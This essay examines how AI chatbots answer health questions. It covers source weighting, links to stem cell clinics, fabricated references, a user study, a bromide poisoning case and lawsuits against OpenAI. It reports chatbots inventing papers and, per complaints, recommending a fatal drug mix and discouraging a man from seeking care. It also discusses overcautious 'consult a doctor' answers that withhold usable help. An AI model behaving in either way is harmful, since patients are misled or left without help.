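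Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that 540 queries, tested for five cities in Europe and North America, produced 5,025 links, or about nine per answer. Research institutions accounted for 49.1% of the links, for-profit businesses selling treatments for 23.4% (an average of about two per answer), news media for 11.9%, community organisations for 9.7%, and governments and other public institutions for 3.7%. The chatbots therefore linked to sellers about six times as often as to public bodies.

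| Chatbot | Share of its links that led to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Health authorities have little reason to publish a page on every unproven treatment, while a clinic has every reason to publish one on each disease it claims to treat. The differences between the chatbots suggest that such a data void is at most half the explanation, because Grok and Claude evidently found sources other than the clinics' pages for the same questions.

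Snyder and his colleagues counted links, which shows where the chatbots sent people but not how much of each answer came from a clinic. An answer might state that no stem cell treatment for autism has been proven and still link to a company that sells one. That would be better than an endorsement, but a desperate parent might still follow the link. In *How much do you trust your AI chatbot with medical advice?*, Paracy (2026) describes chatbots directing users to unregulated information from private providers, which fits the evidence better than saying that they recommended the treatments.

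About a sixth of the for-profit links, or some 200, led to clinics that don't offer stem cells. They provide applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people, which none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe that these clinics published pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches. That is a reasonable inference about their motives, but a clinic might also write such a page to warn parents against stem cell treatments, and it would attract the same readers.

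The problem predates the study. *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far* (May 2024), a post on the stem cell research blog The Niche, reported that AI Overviews often used the websites of unproven clinics as sources, in one case for an answer about cerebral palsy. The post also criticized Google's ordinary search for having ranked such clinics level with or above the US National Institutes of Health and universities for years. An answer system that treats search rank as a sign of reliability would give these clinics at least as much weight as those institutions.

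### What less weight for forums would have changed

The cases differ in what went wrong, and also in how firmly anyone has established it.

| Case | What failed | Evidence about the source | Would less weight for forums have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kratom and heroin | The system took weak sources at face value | The tester opened the linked posts | Only with other sources to use, or a refusal to answer |
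| Bixonimania | Weak sources looked like research | At least one answer matched an invented detail | Perhaps for the blog posts, but not for the preprints |
| Stem cell clinics | Commercial pages did well on a thinly covered subject | Researchers counted the links | No |
| Advice on pancreatic cancer | Possibly, the system misread a good source | No published trace | Probably not |

Bixonimania is the most instructive case because even a correct low weight might have made no difference. A weight helps a system choose between sources, but if the only pages on a subject are two blog posts, one of them will rank first however low the weight for blogs is. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's reranking method, blogs have a weight of 0.50, so a blog post with a similarity of 0.9 to the question scores 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45. That low score still puts the post first if no other page scores higher.

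To prevent this, the system needs a minimum standard as well as a ranking. If it refused to use any document that scored below 0.6, the NHS page in the earlier warfarin example would pass with 0.70, but the systematic review would fail with 0.59 because its wording was less similar to the question. Applying the minimum to the source's weight alone would be better, because the review would then pass easily and the blog would fail. If no document passed for a question about bixonimania, the system could reply that it had found no reliable source for a disease by that name.

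Preprints are harder to stop in this way. If a program mistook a preprint for a peer-reviewed paper, it would give the preprint a weight of 0.95, more than a government page. The format of a scientific article is easy to imitate, as is the style of the discharge notes in which models accepted false advice. Preprint servers resemble forums in that people with an account can post work before any expert has reviewed it, so a rule would have to cover unreviewed text in general, not just forums, to catch preprints. Even that rule would have missed the article in *Cureus*, which had passed peer review.

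The system could also look the disease up in a medical reference work, as Alber and colleagues' screen does with its knowledge graph. Bixonimania would have failed that test, but so would "long COVID" in the summer of 2020, when thousands of people had it and no reference work listed it. When a condition has no entry, the system should therefore say that it isn't established, which was true of both, rather than that it doesn't exist.

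Giving forums less weight can help a bad source rise. *Kratom Reddit Discussions* (2026) is a sales text on a web address belonging to France's competition authority, presumably posted without the authority's approval. It praises Reddit's "unfiltered experiences and honest reviews" of kratom and invites the reader to buy the drug. A system that judged the text by its domain would give it a government weight of 0.90, but would give the real Reddit threads, which include warnings about dependence, only 0.40. No one has shown that an answer system has used this text, but it would get around a rule designed to keep Reddit's advice on kratom away from patients.

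A system weighing the clinics' pages should consider that the clinics sell the treatment. It shouldn't exclude all sellers, because hospitals and pharmacies also charge for what they describe, and many of their pages are accurate. It could instead weight a page according to the claim, as with forum posts. A clinic's website is a good source for the clinic's address and prices, but it should carry almost no weight on whether the clinic's treatment works. In the Simon Fraser study, this rule would have been more useful than any rule about forums, though the system would have to recognise when a business is presenting itself as a research centre.

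### Whether newer systems choose better sources

Individual failures can't show how common such answers are. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* summarises a *BMJ Open* audit of five popular chatbots. The main result, given in the title, combines two grades, so it doesn't mean that half the answers were dangerous.

The answers are also old, so the audit provides little evidence about the much stronger models that the same companies offer now. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the researchers collected the answers in February 2025 by asking Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions in each of five categories, including stem cells.

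The researchers also asked each chatbot for ten scientific references at a time. As Stuff reports, the median list scored 40% for completeness, and none of the 25 lists was fully accurate. The errors included wrong authors, broken links and papers that didn't exist.

An invented paper is a different failure from the four cases because there is no source to weigh. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes references in published articles that combined an invented title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. The links in these references work, so a program that checks them has to compare the cited title with the title of the linked paper. In one article about urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

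For that study, the researchers asked 26 models to supply references for passages of biomedical text. They distinguished between models that invented a paper, declined to answer, or named a real paper but got its details wrong. Wrong details are a nuisance, but an invented paper can make a false medical claim look scientifically supported. Their overall conclusion, published in September 2026, is in the title, so this problem at least has persisted beyond the models of early 2025.

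*Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less* (Goodwin, 2026) reports figures on which websites the products cite, from Semrush, a company that sells search-marketing tools. YouTube was the most cited social media site in AI Overviews. Reddit dominated ChatGPT's social media citations, even though those citations fell overall. The figures aren't specific to health, and a count of domains can't distinguish a hospital's YouTube channel from a supplement seller's.

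Even a perfect count of reputable domains would not show whether an answer represents its sources accurately, as the advice on pancreatic cancer may illustrate. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an independent audit, treats source quality and the fidelity of claims to their sources as separate questions. A product could improve on one while getting worse on the other.

Neither the Semrush figures nor the Simon Fraser study shows whether newer systems choose better medical sources, because neither compares successive versions of one product on the same health questions. The differences between companies are much clearer than any change over time. On the same questions about stem cells, more than half of Llama's links led to businesses selling treatments, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of Grok's.

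## From a wrong answer to a medical decision

Researchers traced medical answers to stem cell clinics and fake preprints, but they didn't follow the patients who read those answers. A wrong answer injures a patient only if she sees it, believes it, acts on it and comes to harm by doing so. The probability of the whole sequence is

P(injury) = P(seen) × P(believed | seen) × P(acted | believed) × P(injured | acted)

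where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that 100,000 people see a dangerous answer, 40% of them believe it, 10% of the believers act on it, and 1% of those who act come to harm. These invented figures give 40 injuries, although each reader's risk was only 1 in 2,500. A doctor who treated one of the 40 would have little reason to suspect that there were 39 others.

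### Seeing the answer

About a third of adults were using AI for health information or advice by March 2026, according to a poll cited in DeVerna, Yan and colleagues' *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* (2026). Spivey notes that people sometimes use AI without realising it, because Google blends its AI overviews into the search results. Van Kolfschooten and Gross point out in *Invisible prescribers* (2025) that someone who asks Google "Can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets?" now gets a confident AI-generated answer in a box at the top of the page.

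OpenAI's ChatGPT Health lets people connect their medical records and Apple Health data, and can then make suggestions unprompted, according to *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (Austria, 2026). Austria warns that a suggestion can sound complete even when the records behind it are not. A patient's record may well list her warfarin but omit the St John's wort she bought in a shop. The system could then fail to warn her that the two interact, even if it used only the best sources.

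### Believing it and checking it

One of DeVerna's co-authors went to an emergency room, learned that he had gallstones, and was told to watch his diet. He searched Google for "diet for gallstones" and got a clear AI summary of a diet that would supposedly get rid of them, with a link to a Mayo Clinic article. The article described the remedy as ineffective and risky. A reader who trusted the summary because it cited the Mayo Clinic would have discovered the mistake only by opening the link.

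Van Kolfschooten and Gross write that AI summaries reduce clicks by design. An experiment at the University of Georgia and Pennsylvania State University, described in the Russian newspaper Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), gives some idea of how many people check an answer when checking is easy. The researchers told 477 American adults that they were testing Aida, a new health assistant based on ChatGPT. In fact, all the participants saw the same prepared conversation, which contained false health claims.

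One version of Aida made small talk, remembered earlier details and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. Participants found this version less cold and mechanical, and that impression was associated with greater trust in its answers, including the false ones. This version didn't make them think Aida was more accurate or objective.

The researchers also varied whether participants could verify the claims. A "check this information" button that didn't work had almost no effect on trust. Participants who checked the information rated it much less trustworthy, but only 61 of the 122 who were free to skip checking pressed the button.

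That half may overstate how many people open the sources of a real answer, because pressing a button is easier than finding one sentence on a long page. But a real patient has more at stake than someone reading a scripted conversation. The experiment also tested only false claims, so it can't show whether checking would make people trust a correct answer more.

### People do worse than the chatbot they consult

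The best evidence on what people decide comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK ten medical scenarios. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly develops a severe headache. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

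Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Right course of action, model alone | Named a relevant condition, model alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to a participant |
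|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for participants with a chatbot. On this measure, the chatbot users did not differ significantly from the control group.

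The last column of the table shows that a model that could name the condition from the full scenario often failed to do so in conversation. This was partly because people left out important symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16. Participants added symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

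Even when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were correct, so they were barely better than chance at choosing the correct suggestions. One participant justified a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

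Ordinary tests would not have predicted this. In several cases a model scored over 80% on related medical exam questions, while the people using it scored below 20%. Language models simulating patients also did better than real people, identifying relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases.

All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's. A newer chatbot might ask better questions, which would help when users leave out symptoms, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher test scores will lead to better decisions. Their participants were also imagining an illness, without the fear that goes with a real one.

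The study tested how people use a chatbot and did not involve poisoned sources. The models usually had the right medical information, so better source weights would have helped these participants little. The study also does not show how many people would follow planted advice. Some might ignore it, as some participants ignored good advice. But "Yes, you can take both" is much easier to remember and act on than a list of possible diagnoses, especially for a patient who was hoping to hear it.

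### Three months of sodium bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by the patient's clinicians in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and said he took no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the doctors held him involuntarily.

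Bromism is poisoning by bromide, a chemical relative of the chloride in table salt. Bromide was once common in sedatives, and bromism may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century. The man's bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. His chloride level had appeared too high in an early blood test because the usual test registers bromide as chloride.

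When he had improved enough to explain, he told the doctors that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). Surprised to find only advice on eating less sodium, he decided to eliminate chloride instead, as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online and continued for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after leaving.

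This case includes all four steps, from a reported answer to a measured injury, but the answer can't be traced to a source. The doctors didn't have a record of the conversation and wrote that they would never know exactly what answer ChatGPT had given the patient. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the response included bromide and a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

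The man could have been misled even if every page behind the answer was accurate. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, and the doctors thought he had probably read about such a use. If so, a reliable chemistry reference could have supported the answer, and the mistake was applying it to food. His question was also close to a data void, since hardly anyone writes about removing chloride from a diet.

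Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI referred a reporter to its terms, which say that its services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions. In October 2026, Illingworth put the question to four current chatbots, as described in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*. None suggested bromide, and he considered the answers good apart from what they left out. This is encouraging, but a single trial of a famous case is a weak test because newer models may have trained on the news coverage.

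### What the lawsuits allege

In May 2026 the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over his death from an overdose the year before. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) quotes the complaint, according to which ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of kratom and the sedative Xanax on the day of the overdose and suggested that he could add the antihistamine Benadryl. Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death* adds that the chatbot allegedly proposed Xanax to relieve nausea from a high dose of kratom. Nelson died from a combination of Xanax, kratom and alcohol.

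Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and Altman on 22 July 2026. He had spent weeks asking ChatGPT about his symptoms. According to Austria's account of the complaint, the chatbot called a new tenderness "not something dangerous" and told him that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." On 13 July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs. He survived, but says he lost his job, his ministry and his home. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), his central allegation is that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking treatment.

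The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes this case as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. The Nelson family had made much the same claim ten weeks earlier, although their case concerned drug use rather than an undiagnosed illness.

These are allegations, and a complaint quotes the parts of a conversation that help the plaintiff. To decide whether the advice caused the injury, a court would have to consider what would have happened to each man without it. Winters might have stayed at home anyway, or a doctor might have missed the clot. In Nelson's case, the court would also have to consider the role of the alcohol.

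The published accounts don't identify any web page as the source of the answers. Nobody has shown a link between ChatGPT's advice about kratom and the Reddit posts cited by Reddit Answers, which is a different product. The quoted reassurance to Winters reads more like a chatbot adapting to a religious user than a claim copied from a website.

The two sides disagree mainly about responsibility. Matthew Bergman, one of Winters's attorneys, says that a physician who gave such advice would be guilty of malpractice, while an OpenAI spokesperson says that "ChatGPT is not a doctor" and is no substitute for medical care (MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026)). Both suits ask the court to pause ChatGPT Health, and Winters's asks that the pause last until independent auditors have examined the product. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to users across the US the day after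 Winters sued. He had used an older version of ChatGPT that was not connected to his records, so his experience is only indirect evidence about the newer product.

### Harm without a public record

Three known patients are weak evidence of how many others there are because, as DeVerna's co-author Filippo Menczer argues, harm from AI health answers leaves no record outside the platform. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes a similar point about propaganda in chatbots' answers. Anyone can see a false post on social media and flag it or count its readers, but a chatbot's false answer appears in a private conversation.

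The bromide case supports Menczer's argument. The man didn't mention the bromide when he arrived, and the doctors identified it only because his blood results were so strange. A more common injury, such as a stroke in a patient whose warfarin had stopped working, might never lead anyone to ask what the patient had read.

Researchers have some access to real conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people were paid to share, including conversations about health. But people who sell their chat histories may differ from those who don't, and a conversation doesn't show what the user did next.

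*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that simulated tests from outside miss harm that arises from personal use, because personalised systems adapt to what they remember. An auditor with a new account might get a sound warning about St John's wort, while a patient who has complained for weeks about prescription drugs gets a softer one. DeVerna and colleagues add that health agencies used to check a small number of announcements before publication, but could not check millions of individual variants.

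Several studies instead measure how dangerous the answers could be. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) discusses NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 clinical cases that a panel of 29 physicians helped develop. The share of answers with the potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures are alarming, but they describe answers to selected cases, before anyone has believed or acted on them, so they don't measure how many users come to severe harm.

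Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* reports that 115 British health charities and organisations signed an open letter on the subject. They have good reasons to worry, but the amount of concern does not measure the amount of harm, because these organisations cannot count injuries any better than anyone else.

Menczer and his co-authors propose, among other measures, channels for reporting harm, access for independent researchers, and labelling. A reporting channel would have helped the doctors in the bromide case if it had let the patient release his conversation, with the date, the model version and any sources the model had retrieved. Investigators could then tell whether the system had repeated a planted claim or misapplied a good page. Labels would help people who don't realise that an answer came from AI.

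Reports alone wouldn't establish how common injuries are, because nobody would know how many people had received similar advice and come to no harm. Researchers would need data from the companies to find out. They would also need to count benefits, which are just as hard to see, since a patient who goes to hospital in time because of a chatbot has no reason to report it.

### How safe is safe enough

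A patient has to decide without knowing any of these rates. Let p be the probability that an action is safe, B the benefit if it is, and H the harm if it isn't, with benefit and harm measured on the same scale. On average, acting gains her

pB − (1 − p)H

which is positive only if

p > H / (H + B)

Equivalently, the odds that the action is safe must exceed H/B.

| Harm compared with benefit | Probability of safety needed | Odds needed |
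|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 5 times as large | 83% | 5 to 1 |
| 50 times as large | 98% | 50 to 1 |
| 500 times as large | 99.8% | 500 to 1 |

A bad dinner is about as unpleasant as a good one is pleasant, so a recommendation that is right 60% of the time is enough to choose a restaurant. Combining St John's wort with warfarin could lead to a stroke, and the herb may be only slightly better than the next best treatment for the patient's depression. If the harm is 50 times that benefit, she needs to be about 98% sure that the combination is safe.

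Forum comments can rarely provide that much certainty. In the earlier odds calculation, a comment with a reliability of 0.6 multiplied the odds by 1.5. Starting from even odds, with no official guidance, she would need ten independent commenters who all called the combination safe. If each comment only reports that somebody felt fine, which multiplies the odds by about 1.03, she would need 126 comments. If she also had to overcome official guidance against the combination, with a reliability of 0.95, she would need 221, all from different people.

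For someone with symptoms of a blood clot, staying at home is a sensible choice only if the symptoms are very unlikely to be dangerous, because an untreated clot is so much worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital. "It's nothing to worry about" therefore needs much stronger evidence than "Get this checked today."

The rule treats a small chance of a disaster as equivalent to a larger chance of a lesser harm, and a patient who especially fears a stroke may reasonably want a threshold above 98%. The harm also varies between patients, since some people on warfarin have a much higher risk of clots than others. A system that has no record of why a patient takes warfarin can't calculate her threshold precisely, but even a rough estimate is enough to rule out relying on a forum for this question.

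### What this requires of an answer

An answer about combining drugs has to make clear whether the combination is 90% or 98% likely to be safe, and ordinary phrases like "generally safe" could mean either. Checking 20 answers isn't enough for a developer to show that its system is right at least 98% of the time when it calls a combination safe. Even if the testers found no mistakes, they would need about 150 randomly chosen answers to be 95% confident.

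The wording of the question affects how good the answer is. According to Céline Gounder's *AI Health Podcasts Are Multiplying Faster Than Anyone Can Check Them*, the five chatbots in the *BMJ Open* audit from early 2025 did well on simple yes-or-no questions, but nearly a third of their answers to open-ended ones were highly problematic. Her example of an open-ended question is "What alternative therapies treat cancer?" Yes-or-no questions aren't always better for the patient, though. Some of Bean and colleagues' participants asked questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot could tell them. A good answer system would ask about the other symptoms before it replied.

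Since many people won't open a link, the answer should name its most important source in the text and say what that source advises. For example, it could say "The NHS says people on warfarin should not take St John's wort." A patient who reads this can check the claim, and she knows where the advice comes from even if she doesn't check it.

A third option is to ask a pharmacist. Suppose that the pharmacist always knows whether the combination is safe and that asking costs c in time and trouble. The patient will then take the herb only if it is safe, so asking gains her pB − c on average. This is better than taking it without asking when (1 − p)H > c, and better than leaving it alone when pB > c. She should therefore ask when

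c/B < p < 1 − c/H

If the benefit is 1, the harm 50 and the burden of asking 0.1, this range runs from 10% to 99.8%. Official guidance against St John's wort, with a reliability of 0.95, leaves a 5% chance that the combination is safe. That is below the range, so the system should simply tell her not to start it. For a newly launched extract that no regulator has mentioned, the chance might be 30%, which is within the range, so the system should send her to a pharmacist with the product's name and her list of medicines.

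A standard disclaimer doesn't help a patient tell which answers she needs to check with a doctor. OpenAI's terms tell users not to rely on its output as a "sole source", but that warning applies equally to questions about toothbrushes and warfarin. Ending every answer with a recommendation to see a doctor has the same problem.

### People without a doctor

The decision to consult AI is different for patients who struggle to get medical care. Joseph (2025) describes patients in low- and middle-income countries who face long waits, few health workers and language barriers. For them, AI is free, fast and available in many languages, and it has begun to replace triage. DeVerna and colleagues mention further benefits that also apply in rich countries, such as getting plain-language explanations at any hour and without embarrassment.

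If c is greater than B, asking is never worthwhile, and the patient has to decide from the answer alone. She still needs to be 98% sure before taking the herb, so "Don't combine them" remains the right advice, and it is useful even if she can't reach a pharmacist.

Caution does more harm when the treatment is safe and delay is dangerous. A parent far from a clinic might ask what to do for a child with diarrhoea. Oral rehydration solution, a mixture of clean water, sugar and salt in the right proportions, is a long-established treatment. If its benefit is 20 times the harm it might do, the threshold is only about 5%. An answer of only "Please consult a doctor" would leave the child without treatment the parent could start immediately. The answer should include how to prepare the solution and which signs mean the child needs a clinic, however far away.

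Excessive caution can also burden health services. Bean and colleagues point out that developers may have an incentive to make chatbots recommend a doctor or an emergency department too readily. They found no significant evidence that chatbot users judged their scenarios to be more urgent than the control group did, and participants in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

The people with the fewest alternatives to a chatbot may also get the worst answers. DeVerna and colleagues report that answers are substantially less accurate and less consistent in languages other than English. A developer who tests only in English could therefore set a level of caution that is sensible for patients with a pharmacist nearby but wrong for those who have only the chatbot.
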